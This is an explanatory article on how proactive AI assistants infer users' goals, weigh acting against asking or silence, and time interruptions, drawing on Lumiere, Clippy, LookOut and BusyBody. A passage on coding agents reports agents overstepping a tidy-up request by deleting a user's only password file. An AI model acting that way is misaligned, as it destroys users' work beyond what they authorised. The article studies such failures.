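# How AI assistants infer unstated goals and help without disrupting the user

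## How an assistant guesses a goal, and what a wrong guess costs

People rarely tell an AI assistant everything they are trying to achieve, so it has to infer the rest from what they do, write and correct. A proactive assistant, which offers help or acts without waiting for a request, relies on this inference most because it has no instruction to follow.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 Microsoft Research paper by Horvitz, listed common faults of software that acts on a user's behalf, beginning with "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users". ("Mixed-initiative" describes an interface in which either the person or the software may start the next step.) The list also included bad timing and too little thought about the benefits and drawbacks of acting automatically. Even when software guesses the goal correctly, its help can do more harm than good if it comes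 at a bad moment or in a form the person did not want.

### From behaviour to belief

Suppose a woman has a folder of forty holiday photos that still have the names her camera gave them. She renames three in a row "Lisbon 01", "Lisbon 02" and "Lisbon 03". She may want all forty renamed, which an assistant could do in a second. Or she may only want to label the three she is about to send to her sister.

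The assistant cannot see her goal, but it can form a belief, meaning a probability for each goal she might have. Suppose one in five people who start renaming files in such a folder want to rename everything. Before looking at how she goes about it, the assistant gives "rename all" a probability of 0.2, which statisticians call the prior.

To learn from her behaviour, the assistant also needs a user model, which describes how a person with a given goal would behave. In this example, two probabilities are enough. Someone who wants every photo renamed would do what she just did with probability 0.6, and would otherwise start elsewhere in the folder or look for a batch command. Someone with a different goal would do what she just did with probability 0.1.

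Bayes' rule combines the prior and the user model. It multiplies the prior for each goal by the probability of the behaviour under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

The calculation is easier to follow with a hundred people. Twenty of them want to rename every file, and twelve of those twenty behave as she did. Of the eighty who want something else, eight behave the same way. That makes twenty people who behave this way, and twelve of them, or 60%, want to rename every file.

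Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, describe this step as an inversion. The user model gives the probability of a behaviour given a goal, and Bayes' rule uses it to find the probability of a goal given the behaviour. The change in belief depends on the ratio between the behaviour's probabilities under the two goals, here 0.6 to 0.1, or six to one. Opening the folder is about as likely under either goal, so it would have left the belief at 0.2. If she now names a fourth photo "Lisbon 04", and the same two probabilities apply, the belief rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

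The result is only as accurate as the user model. If people who want to label just a few photos are tidier than the model assumes, and number them in order with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the same three renamed files support a belief of only one in three.

### Why behaviour is weak evidence

Guessing a goal is difficult partly because several goals can produce the same action. *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) describes a game in which one player has a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, and a helper sees only the moves. The game has 48 possible goals. In one layout, carrying a blue block into room C fits six of them. Lifting a green block off a blue one makes as much progress toward the player's goal but fits twelve, so the helper learns less from it. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a kitchen example. Chopping vegetables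 is a step in making both a salad and a stew, so a robot that sees only the chopping cannot tell which dish the person is making.

People also make mistakes. Gori and colleagues describe a pointing aid that guesses which on-screen target a user is steering the cursor towards. Its user model includes a small probability that she moves the wrong way. Without that allowance, a single slip would give her true target a probability of zero, and no later evidence could raise it, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

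Random slips are easier for an assistant to account for than errors with an underlying cause, such as faulty memory. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of someone who looks for a misplaced phone in several seemingly irrelevant places because she misremembers where she had it. Each step is sensible given what she remembers. An assistant that leaves her memory out of its user model may decide that she is behaving irrationally or is after something else. If the model includes her memory, the assistant can tell that a reminder might be all she needs.

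Sometimes the person does not yet know what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone organising a desk, who may try several arrangements to see what works. A robot that assumes she already knows her preferences will treat the arrangement she has used most as the one she likes best. Chan and colleagues prove that if a person always picks whatever has worked best so far, and the assistant repeats her most frequent choice, the pair can get stuck permanently on an inferior option.

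People's goals can also change while an assistant is helping them. In a scenario from Ghose and colleagues, a robot is fetching water and mixing cement for a mason when a rainstorm stops the outdoor work and the crew goes inside to put up drywall. The site is too noisy for the mason to explain the change. The mason can still use the water to rinse tools but doesn't need more mortar. The robot has to notice that the goal has changed and then decide which of the mason's earlier actions are still evidence of the new one.

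More generally, Gori and colleagues note that for any behaviour, one can construct a set of rewards under which that behaviour is the best possible. Behaviour alone therefore never settles what a person wants. The assistant's guess always depends partly on the prior and the user model, both of which are assumptions that somebody built in or estimated from other data.

### Four options and two errors

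At a belief of 0.6, the assistant in the photo folder has four options. It can act by renaming the other 37 files. It can ask whether she wants that. It can wait to see what she does with the fourth file, or wait until she pauses to make its offer. Or it can stay silent and leave the job to her. Waiting and staying silent look the same on the screen, but an assistant that waits will decide later whether to help.

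Formal models include doing nothing among the assistant's possible actions. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) calls this action "noop", short for "no operation". *ProACT* (2026), which deals with an agent in a group conversation, makes silence an explicit choice at every turn. Human helpers also hold back at times. In Kumar and Steyvers' block game, they often passed on their first turn and began to help later, after seeing more moves.

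An assistant can make two errors when deciding whether to help. A false alarm is help the user did not want, and a missed chance is silence when she would have welcomed help. *PRISM* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent should speak, starts from the observation that false alarms reduce trust and add mental load, while missed chances deprive the user of timely help. *PRISM* also separates the probability that the user needs help from the probability that she would accept it. The woman with the photos may well want all forty renamed and still prefer to do it herself, looking at each picture as she goes.

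The harm from a false alarm depends on what the assistant does. An unwanted question takes her a few seconds to answer. Thirty-seven unwanted new names are much worse, especially if the originals are hard to restore. If the assistant misses a chance to help, she spends some minutes typing. So a belief of 0.6 could justify asking a question but still fall short of the action threshold, the probability above which acting has higher expected value than not acting.

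Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Act or Clarify?* that asking also takes time and effort and delays the work. They expect uncertainty to matter most when a mistake would have serious consequences. Suppose a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" and there are three cabinets. Opening the wrong one does no harm, so the helper might as well try one. If the friend instead asks the helper to knock down "the door" with a sledgehammer and there are two doors, it is worth checking which one the friend meant.

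OpenAI's rules for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, call for the same weighing. They add that trivial questions may waste the user's time and attention, and that stating an assumption the user can correct may be better. In the photo folder, the assistant could show the proposed names in grey beside the old ones, a mild form of action that the user can easily ignore.

### Three kinds of disruption

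The most familiar way to disrupt someone is to take her attention. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), on proactive help for programmers, draws on an older definition of an interruption as "an event that breaks the coherence of an ongoing task". The programmer stops, deals with the interruption, and then has to work out where she left off. That last stage is easy to forget because it comes after the assistant's message has left the screen.

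When an assistant interrupts, people can lose time, accuracy, concentration and goodwill towards it, even if its advice is good. When players in *Oops, Not Now* (2026) complained about a support agent that commented on their moves in a game, they minded that it spoke up unasked while they were still working, and rarely objected to what it told them. According to *Precision Proactivity* (2025), help that comes too often can also reduce people's sense of autonomy and, in the end, their trust. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) examines a less obvious effect called self-threat, in which an offer of help affects how people see themselves and can put them off using the assistant at all.

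An assistant can also disrupt people by changing their work, sometimes without demanding their attention at the time. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are plainly rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth looks like a leftover but is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents in their illustration deleted the password file. Those agents would pass an ordinary test of success because the rubbish was gone. Qu and colleagues treat this as a failure of authorisation, since the agents were capable of the task but misjudged what the request allowed. The user may discover the damage only weeks later, when she needs the file.

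The remaining kind of disruption is taking over a choice. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape the future willfully by taking action. It tests, among other things, whether an assistant leaves important decisions, such as quitting a job, to the user, who should remain the ultimate source of her own actions. The user may not feel disrupted, and in these tests she even asks the assistant to decide for her. Assistants commonly take over smaller choices too. For example, an assistant that renames forty photos by place has also decided that she will look for them later by place, rather than by date or by who is in them.

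Reducing one kind of disruption often increases another. A clarifying question takes the person's attention but protects her work and her choices, so Sturgeon and colleagues generally count such questions as support for agency. They concede that an experienced user may know her request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate useful answer to a question. An assistant that acts in the background saves her attention but puts her work and her choices at risk.

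### A decision with a hidden part

Real help takes many steps, and researchers often model it as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, and the decision-maker chooses an action. The action changes the state with certain probabilities and brings a reward or a penalty. "Markov" means the model assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Solving the model means finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward on average.

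In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the decision-maker may not see the whole state. It has to act on a belief about the state, based on observations that may be incomplete or noisy.

The assistant can see every file name in the photo folder, but it still faces a POMDP because the state has to include the user's goal, which it cannot see. With the same forty names on screen, it should make 37 changes if she wants everything renamed and none if she does not. Fern and colleagues describe a set of ordinary decision processes, one for each possible goal, that all share the same visible states. The assistant is in one of them but cannot see which. It has to infer this from the user's actions, and since an early action may be as informative as the latest one, it has to consider the whole history and not just the current screen.

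Fern and colleagues simplify the problem by keeping the goal fixed from the start of a task to its end, which leaves out the mason who moves indoors, and by treating the user's way of behaving as given. Gori and colleagues prefer to describe the user and the assistant as two decision-makers, because a user may adapt to the assistant, or do something only to show it what she wants. If the user's policy is known in advance, their description reduces to a single-agent model such as a POMDP. An assistance game, in which the person and the assistant share one reward but only the person knows what it depends on, can be reduced in the same way.

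Planning over several steps also gives the assistant a reason to wait or to ask. Neither action renames a photo, so neither has immediate value, but both can give the assistant more information about her goal before it changes a file. If it waits and she names the next file "Lisbon 04", the belief rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and if she does anything else, it drops to 0.4.

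## Microsoft's Office Assistant and the LookOut scheduling tool

In the 1990s, researchers at Microsoft built two systems that inferred what office workers wanted and used this to decide whether to help. Lumiere monitored people's actions in a spreadsheet, and parts of it went into the Office Assistant, best known for its animated paperclip, Clippy. LookOut read email and offered to schedule meetings. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, calls the 1999 paper on LookOut the "foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems".

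### Experts behind the screen

*The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how software can infer a user's needs from her background, her actions and any question she types. The project began in 1993, and in January 1994 the team showed Microsoft's Office division a prototype for Excel.

Horvitz and colleagues distinguish a user's goals from her needs. A goal is the task she is focused on, and a need is information or an automated action that would let her finish it with less time or effort. For example, someone making her hundredth chart has a goal but may have no need.

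To find out how hard it is to infer users' goals, Microsoft researchers ran a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which hidden people play the part of the software. Volunteers with varying experience of Excel worked through a set of spreadsheet tasks. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would follow their activity, occasionally guess how to help, and show its advice on a second monitor. The advice really came from experts in another room, who could see each volunteer's screen, including mouse movements and typing, but did not know which tasks the researchers had set.

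The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but with difficulty. They were usually unsure of the goal and of how much their help would be worth, and sometimes recognised a goal only after some confusion. Wrong guesses did harm because the volunteers read the advice carefully and often took it seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental. When an expert described an irrelevant feature, the volunteer might try it. The expert would see this on the screen, take it as confirmation of the guess, and send more advice that led the volunteer further from the task.

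Any assistant that learns from behaviour can fall into this loop. The user model in the photo-folder example covers only what a person does when left alone. Once the assistant has made a suggestion, some of what she does is a response to it, and an assistant that ignores this will mistake its own influence for evidence about her goal. The experts learned to advise less readily, and began to word their advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...") and split it into small steps. Horvitz and colleagues give no participant numbers or error rates, so it is unclear how common the loop was.

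### From mouse movements to an offer of help

Watching the experts also gave the team a list of clues. Someone who opens one menu after another, or clicks on parts of the screen that do nothing, is probably searching for a feature. A sudden pause after steady work may mean the user is thinking. A user who undoes a command, or closes a dialog box as soon as it opens, probably got something she did not want. Other clues include lingering over one part of a document and reaching a result by a long route when a shortcut exists.

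Excel did not report users' basic actions, so its developers built a special version that gave the researchers a stream of menu visits, selections and other events. The researchers then wrote a small language for defining patterns in that stream, such as "no action for at least t seconds" or "these events in this order with nothing in between". They used it to build up observations they named "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". The language could also stretch or shrink time to suit each user's usual pace, since a long pause for a fast worker may be normal for a slow one.

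These observations fed into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities given its causes. Experts supplied the probabilities. In one part of the network, a pause is more likely when the user would welcome help, but also when something unrelated has distracted her. If she has also just searched through several menus, a need for help becomes the better explanation, because it would account for both the search and the pause. Her expertise and the difficulty of the task also affect how likely she is to need help.

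A full model would track how a user's goal changes from moment to moment, but this makes the calculation much more complex. Lumiere's designers instead inferred the goal separately at each moment and let old evidence fade. Experts gave certain clues a horizon, the length of time or number of actions for which the clue kept its full weight. After that, the probability linking the clue to a goal moved back towards the value it would have had if the clue had never appeared. For some clues, the experts set a half-life in user actions. If it was ten, the probability would be halfway back after ten actions and three-quarters of the way back after twenty. This lets the system follow a changing goal without detecting the change, but clues fade at the same rate even when the goal stays the same.

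The Excel prototype calculated a probability for each of about 40 problems a user might have. If she typed a question, it combined these probabilities with a separate analysis of her words, which covered about 600 terms. It also calculated the probability that she wanted help at that moment, and used only this probability to decide whether to offer help unasked.

The user set the threshold with a control on the help window that Horvitz and colleagues compare to a volume knob. In their example, a user searches through several menus, selects the whole spreadsheet and pauses. The probability crosses her threshold, and a small window appears with suggestions. If she ignores it, the window shows a brief apology and disappears, and the system makes no further offer until its list of likely topics changes. The prototype could also help without interrupting, by counting how often each problem had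 seemed likely during a session and, at the end, suggesting topics to read about later.

### What Microsoft shipped

Office 97 contained a broader and shallower version of this system. The Assistant's models covered up to thousands of goals in each program and took account of the current view and document. But they used only a few simple, recent actions and kept no lasting record of the user's skills. When she typed a question, the Assistant analysed her words without taking her recent actions into account.

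Microsoft also left out the part of Lumiere that decided when to offer help. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the shipped Assistant used neither the probability that a user needed help nor the expected value of offering it. It showed the results of its inference only when the user asked.

People remember the Office Assistant's paperclip for appearing uninvited. Steven Sinofsky, then a manager on the Office team, explains why in Hardcore Software's _042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown_. If a user started a new Word document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant remarked that she seemed to be writing a letter and offered help. Sinofsky calls this trigger "the mistake", but the team thought it acceptable because Word already displayed a tip about its letter-writing feature. Users who accepted the offer got a very complicated series of forms, and most of the options went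 unused.

The Assistant also delivered Office's routine messages, such as asking whether to save a file. It blinked, smiled and perked up when the user stopped typing for a while. Users therefore saw the character often, even when it had no advice to give.

In Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, a member of the Office team recalls that reviewers "nearly universally panned" the Assistant, although the company kept receiving letters from people who loved it. Some of the best-known complaints are doubtful evidence. WNYC Studios' *Mr. Clippy* (2001) played recordings of furious users, including one who threatened to quit, and then explained that the opinions came from a website Microsoft sponsored to promote the next version of Office.

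That version was Office XP, which went on sale on May 31, 2001 with the Assistant switched off by default. Microsoft (2001) said the new software was so easy to use that Clippy was "no longer necessary, or useful". The company removed the Assistant in Office 2007, according to BGR's *What Happened To Clippy?*

### Why the Assistant failed

Someone who types "Dear" and a name is almost certainly writing a letter, so the Assistant's offer to help with one is a poor example of the wrong guesses often blamed for its failure. The Assistant inferred the right goal but had no good evidence that the user needed help. Most people can write a letter without help, and the help on offer was more complicated than the task. Lumiere addressed this problem by separating goals from needs and by separately estimating whether the user wanted help now. Microsoft shipped neither that estimate nor the threshold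 that went with it.

This seems to support a second explanation, that the Assistant would have worked if Microsoft had used more of the research. In a widely repeated account, Microsoft found the original method too cautious and replaced it with a cruder rule so that the paperclip would appear more often. The Lumiere paper confirms that Microsoft left the method out but gives no reason. Sinofsky rejects the idea that his team was to blame for using too little of the technology, and writes in Hardcore Software that the AI "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many possible next steps. Horvitz and colleagues report no trial in which ordinary users worked with the full Lumiere system, so nobody knows whether it would have annoyed them less than the Assistant did.

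Others blame the character. Bill Gates mocked it as a "clown" throughout its development, and Sinofsky recalls that the team expected any controversy to centre on the character rather than its advice. In his Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz found that an assistant's appearance, behaviour and the labels attached to it could all affect how users responded. He interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different assistants to find out whether the idea or its execution was at fault. He concluded that both were, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*.

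The Office Assistant had problems despite extensive testing. From early 1994, the Office team ran its most intensive user research to that date, in several countries. Sinofsky says that most participants were surprised by the feature and many praised it. Technically skilled people were much more hostile, and many wanted to turn it off at once. The tests may have missed the problem because they were short. People who like an offer to help with a letter during a half-hour session can tire of it after seeing it many times.

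### Shneiderman and Maes

When Office 97 was new, computer scientists were arguing about whether software should take the initiative at all. Shneiderman and Maes debated the question at two conferences in 1997 (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*).

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect of each action immediately and can reverse it. He argued that people who can predict what a program will do feel in control of it, and so accept responsibility for the results. He also thought that good displays let people notice things no one would have programmed an agent to look for. In one of his examples, a chart plotted about 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days before officials decided on their treatment. Unexpected lines appeared, which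 the researchers first took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found a group from one county who had been brought in on the same day on the same drugs charge.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, defended software agents that learn a person's habits and act on them without waiting for instructions. She argued that people would have to delegate because computers were becoming more complex while their typical users had less training and more to keep track of. She said she would still want a mechanic to repair her car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it herself. One of her group's agents, Letizia, tracked which web pages a person read and searched ahead through the links on the current page for others the person might like.

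Maes and Shneiderman had different tasks in mind, and an assistant that is right 70% of the time could be welcome in a web browser but dangerous in a cockpit. Maes chose tasks in which mistakes did little harm, and said that a wrong web page was "not a big deal". When asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman replied that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it might have helped.

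By the end, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on much. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table" as long as the visible interface stayed predictable, much as a car's engine adjusts itself while the accelerator always does the same thing. Both doubted the value of animated characters. They still disagreed about initiative. Shneiderman thought people wanted to feel that they had done the job themselves, while Maes thought they sometimes preferred to wait for a suggestion.

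### LookOut

Horvitz responded to this dispute in 1999 with a set of principles for combining the two approaches, which he illustrated with LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's email and calendar software, Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to check her calendar or schedule an appointment. When it helped, it searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct and save. It could interpret phrases such as "later in the week", and it treated "tomorrow" in a message sent yesterday as today.

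The probability came from a support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half relevant to scheduling and half not. Lumiere's experts had to specify how each goal would appear in behaviour, but LookOut learned directly which messages led people to their calendars. This was practical because it had only one goal to recognise. If far fewer than half of a person's real messages concern meetings, a classifier trained on an even split may overestimate the probability unless something corrects for the difference. LookOut could keep learning from its user by recording a message as relevant if she opened her calendar soon after reading it.

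Depending on the probability that the user wanted help, LookOut did nothing, asked whether to help, or helped without asking. In one mode, an animated character spoke the question aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "not now". Users could also choose a manual mode, in which LookOut acted only when they clicked its icon.

Horvitz found that even the right offer could come too soon, while the person was still reading. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service. The delay grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. LookOut used such a curve to decide how long to wait, and could fit a new one to each user. But the study measured when people asked for help, and they might welcome an unrequested offer at a different moment.

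The table gives Horvitz's twelve principles with the features of LookOut that illustrate them.

| Principle | In LookOut |
|---|---|
| Automate only where it adds real value | Saves the user from finding the right day and typing in the details |
| Allow for uncertainty about goals | Gives a probability that she wants to schedule |
| Time help to suit the user's attention | Waits longer after a long message |
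| Weigh costs, benefits and uncertainty | Acts only when acting has the highest expected value |
| Ask when the answer would settle an important doubt | Asks before scheduling at middling probabilities |
| Make it easy to start and stop the service | Starts with a click on an icon and stops at "go away" |
| Keep wrong guesses cheap | Apologises and disappears if she does not reply |
| Do less when less certain | Shows a whole week if it cannot identify the day |
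| Let the user refine the result | Leaves the appointment open for editing |
| Behave politely | Follows the model of a courteous butler |
| Remember recent interactions | No specific feature described |
| Keep learning | Retrains on her messages on a schedule she can set |

Horvitz reports no comparison of people working with and without LookOut, so the paper explains the reasons for the design without measuring its benefits.

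### Deriving the action threshold

The rule for choosing what to do needs a probability and a set of utilities, numbers that express how good or bad each outcome is for the user. In the simplest case the assistant either acts or does not, and the user either has the goal or does not, so there are four outcomes. If p is the probability that she has the goal, the expected values are:

value of acting = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

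value of not acting = p × u(not act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(not act, no goal)

To find the threshold, set the two equal. Let B be the benefit of acting when she has the goal, which is u(act, goal) − u(not act, goal). Let C be the cost of acting when she does not, which is u(not act, no goal) − u(act, no goal). At the threshold p*, the expected benefit exactly balances the expected cost:

p* × B = (1 − p*) × C

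p* = C / (B + C)

If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the assistant should act only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 0.5. That threshold rises to 0.9 if the harm is nine times the benefit.

In the photo folder, suppose renaming all the files is worth 10 if the woman wants it and −6 if she does not, while silence is worth 0 either way. Then B is 10, C is 6, and the threshold is 6/16, or 0.375. If the assistant can only rename the files or stay silent, and it believes the probability that she wants them renamed is 0.6, it should rename them.

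But the assistant can also ask. Suppose asking is worth 8 if she wants the files renamed and −2 if she does not. The 8 is slightly less than the 10 for acting because she has to answer the question first. Asking is better than silence when 8p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 10p − 6(1 − p) > 8p − 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3. So silence is best below 0.2, asking is best from 0.2 to about 0.67, and acting is best above that. The option to ask raises the threshold for acting from 0.375 to about 0.67, so at p = 0.6 the assistant should ask.

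Now suppose she is concentrating hard on choosing pictures for her sister. Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when a person is absorbed in something else. If the harm rises to 30 for unwanted renaming and 16 for an unwanted question, the same belief leads to a different choice.

| Option | If wanted | If unwanted | Expected value at 0.6 | If unwanted while concentrating | Expected value at 0.6 while concentrating |
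|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the files | 10 | −6 | 3.6 | −30 | −6 |
| Ask | 8 | −2 | 4 | −16 | −1.6 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant should now stay silent, although it is no less sure of her goal than before. Asking is worthwhile only if its belief is above 0.67, and acting is better than asking only above 0.875. If she names a fourth photo "Lisbon 04" and the belief rises to 0.9, the assistant should rename the files, though this is only slightly better than asking.

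Other circumstances lower the threshold for asking. Horvitz gives the example of a user in a hurry, who loses more when the assistant misses a chance to help. If silence is worth −5 when she wants the files renamed, and the other numbers are as they were before she began to concentrate, asking becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 0.13. The threshold between asking and acting stays at 0.67 because it doesn't depend on the value of silence.

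### Where the numbers come from

The main objection to this method is that nobody gives the assistant these utilities. The woman with the photos has never considered whether an unwanted question is worth −2 or −16, and the assistant cannot find the answer on her screen. Choosing utilities is harder when several things compete for the user's attention. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines a personal assistant that receives a warning about a system at work, some family messages about a school event and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. The work warning should come first, unless the family messages report that the user's child is on the way to hospital. Ferreira points out that the signals themselves do not determine the order.

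Horvitz's solution was to supply default utilities and let users change them. LookOut also let people skip the utilities and set two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. Setting them is fairly easy because each depends only on the ratio of the harm of unwanted help to the benefit of wanted help. A user who wants questions only above a probability of 0.2 is in effect judging an unwanted question to be a quarter as bad as a wanted one is good. She can set that threshold by moving a slider until the interruptions feel about right.

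A designer who doesn't use utilities still makes the same judgement, but less openly. Whoever decided that typing "Dear" should always bring up an offer of help assumed that the benefit to people who wanted it outweighed the annoyance to everyone else. Writing that assumption down as numbers would at least have let the Office team dispute it.

The numbers can also be rough. With a belief of 0.6 and the original benefits, asking remains the best choice as long as the penalty for an unwanted question is below 12 and the penalty for unwanted renaming is at least 3 higher. Near a threshold, the two best options have almost the same expected value, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Large errors do more harm. An assistant that uses the relaxed numbers while the woman is concentrating will ask when it should stay silent, and one that is a little more confident will rename her files.

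A fixed slider is not enough because the right setting changes with what the user is doing. Horvitz allowed the utilities to depend on the user's attention, but LookOut's timing model used only the length of the message. Later systems, including BusyBody and PITCH, estimate from data how disruptive an interruption would be at a given moment. The utility of asking can also be partly calculated, because a question is useful only if the answer could change what the assistant does. Lumiere's researchers experimented with this value of information, and REVOIR later used it to choose between asking and acting.

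The four utilities describe a single decision, so better estimates for each moment would still leave out how interruptions add up. A person who every morning dismisses the same offer to help with a letter may come to ignore the assistant altogether, even when she needs it. Lumiere's prototype partly addressed this by not repeating an ignored offer until the likely topics had changed.

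## BusyBody and PITCH, two ways to measure when interruption is welcome

In 2003 and 2004, researchers at Microsoft built two systems, the Interruption Workbench and BusyBody, that tracked what a person was doing to estimate, from moment to moment, how disruptive an interruption would be. PITCH, a benchmark from October 2026, instead starts with a useful message and has the people in a group chat say at what point they would have wanted to read it.

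### Labelling a working day on video

*Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) describes how the Interruption Workbench learned from recordings of people at work. A camera behind the worker filmed her screen and part of her office. Software logged which program she was using, whether she was typing, how often she switched programs, and signs that she had finished something, such as sending a message or closing a file. The software also checked her calendar, detected nearby conversation and tracked whether she was facing the screen.

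Afterwards, she watched the video and marked each point at which the cost of interrupting her changed between low, medium and high. She could also put a price on each level by saying how many dollars she would have paid to avoid a phone call, for example, or a silent alert on the screen. From the labels and the logged events, the software built a Bayesian network that estimated the probability of each level at any moment. The expected cost of an interruption is then an average weighted by those probabilities:

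expected cost = sum over all states of (probability of the state, given the evidence) × (cost of the interruption in that state)

Suppose a phone call costs a worker $4 when the level is high, $1 when it is medium and nothing when it is low. If these levels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected cost is $2.30.

The same averaging can help with the photo folder, where an unwanted question did 2 units of harm if the woman was relaxed and 16 if she was concentrating. If the assistant considers the two equally likely, the expected harm of an unwanted question is 9. A question is worth 8 if she wants the files renamed. If the probability of that is 0.6, the expected value of asking is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 9, or 1.2, so the assistant should ask. With the same 0.6, it should stay silent once the probability that she is concentrating rises above about 0.71.

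Horvitz and Apacible tested the method on two people, with five hours of recordings from each. They divided the recordings into two-second slices, trained a model for each person on 85% of the slices and tested it on the rest. The models identified the right level 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other. Guessing each person's most common level every time would have scored 53% and 37%. Models that used only computer activity scored 64% and 60%, so most of the useful evidence came from the computer rather than the camera, microphone or calendar.

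These accuracies may overstate performance on a new working day. The first person's level changed only 202 times in 9,384 slices, so it stayed the same for about a minute and a half on average. Because Horvitz and Apacible chose the test slices at random, most of them probably had near-identical neighbours in the training data.

A model trained on one person also failed on the other, scoring 28% and 32%, which is worse than guessing. A burst of switching between programs may mean intense work for one person and idle browsing for another. Each new user would therefore have to supply their own labels, and few people would watch hours of video of themselves to do it.

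### Interrupting people to learn when not to

*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) collected the labels while people worked. From time to time, a harp sounded softly and a small panel appeared with two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". Users chose how many times an hour this could happen. An earlier version had offered three levels, but people found two easier to judge.

If the user did not answer within a minute, the panel disappeared. BusyBody counted the missing answer as "busy" if she was using the computer or talking to someone. That is a reasonable guess, but it would mislabel a user who ignored the panel because she was tired of it.

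BusyBody recorded much the same computer activity as the Workbench, along with the time, the day of the week and the user's location, which it worked out from wireless signals. Four Microsoft employees used it for several weeks. For one of them, a program manager, the strongest clue was the number of different windows visited in the previous five minutes.

| Participant | Labelled cases | Accuracy |
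|---|---|---|
| Program manager | 2,365 | 87% |
| Leader of a software team | 789 | 70% |
| Software developer | 1,449 | 85% |
| Software developer | 470 | 71% |

The two people with the most labelled cases had the most accurate models. But Horvitz and colleagues do not report how often each person was busy, so it is unclear how much the models improved on guessing. If the program manager was busy 85% of the time, a model that always predicted "busy" would have done almost as well.

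Participants said the panel was somewhat annoying. This is a drawback of the method, because the models needed hundreds of answers and each one required an interruption.

BusyBody passed its estimate to other programs, which could use it to hold back messages. For example, if a user put the cost of an alert at one dollar when she was busy and nothing when she was free, a 70% chance that she was busy made the expected cost 70 cents. An email program could deliver the alert only if the expected cost was below a limit she had set with a slider. The 2004 study measured how well BusyBody predicted people's answers, but did not test whether they worked better or felt calmer when programs held messages back. Microsoft later built BusyBody into the Assistant, a system that sat outside Horvitz's office for several years and arranged meetings with him, according to the company's page on *Learning and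 Reasoning About Interruption*.

### What an interruption costs

A person who clicks "Busy" is reporting a feeling, and she may not know how much an interruption disrupts her work. Experiments can measure part of this disruption directly. At Cardiff University, Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones interrupted people during a simple seven-step computer task. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) reports that even after a five-second interruption, people took longer than normal to complete the next step while they found their place.

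The resumption lag is the time a person takes to resume a task after an interruption. Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, used it as an objective measure of how disruptive an interruption is. They interrupted people at various boundaries within their tasks to see how well a task's structure predicts the lag. Earlier systems had ignored this structure and relied on cues such as activity in the interface. Structure plausibly matters because it affects how much a person has to remember. The woman with the photos has little to remember just after she finishes a name, but halfway through typing one she has to remember what she was about to write.

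Office workers already look for such breakpoints. Gloria Mark, who studies work at the University of California, Irvine, told Gallup that people who sit near their collaborators can hear when a colleague reaches a natural break, and then rush over. These workers had more interruptions than others, but they worked significantly longer on a project before switching.

Mark's interview, which The News & Advance dates to 2006, also contains the figure behind the popular claim that people need 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. Her team shadowed 36 managers, analysts, developers and other office workers for three days and timed everything they did. The workers returned to 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. In between, they typically worked on about two other tasks.

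The figure therefore measures how long the work was left waiting, not how long people needed to regain their concentration. Much of the 23 minutes may have gone into other useful work. The figure also excludes the 18% of interrupted work that people did not resume that day. An assistant that counted every pop-up as a 23-minute disruption would greatly overestimate the effect of a message that the user closes in two seconds and forgets.

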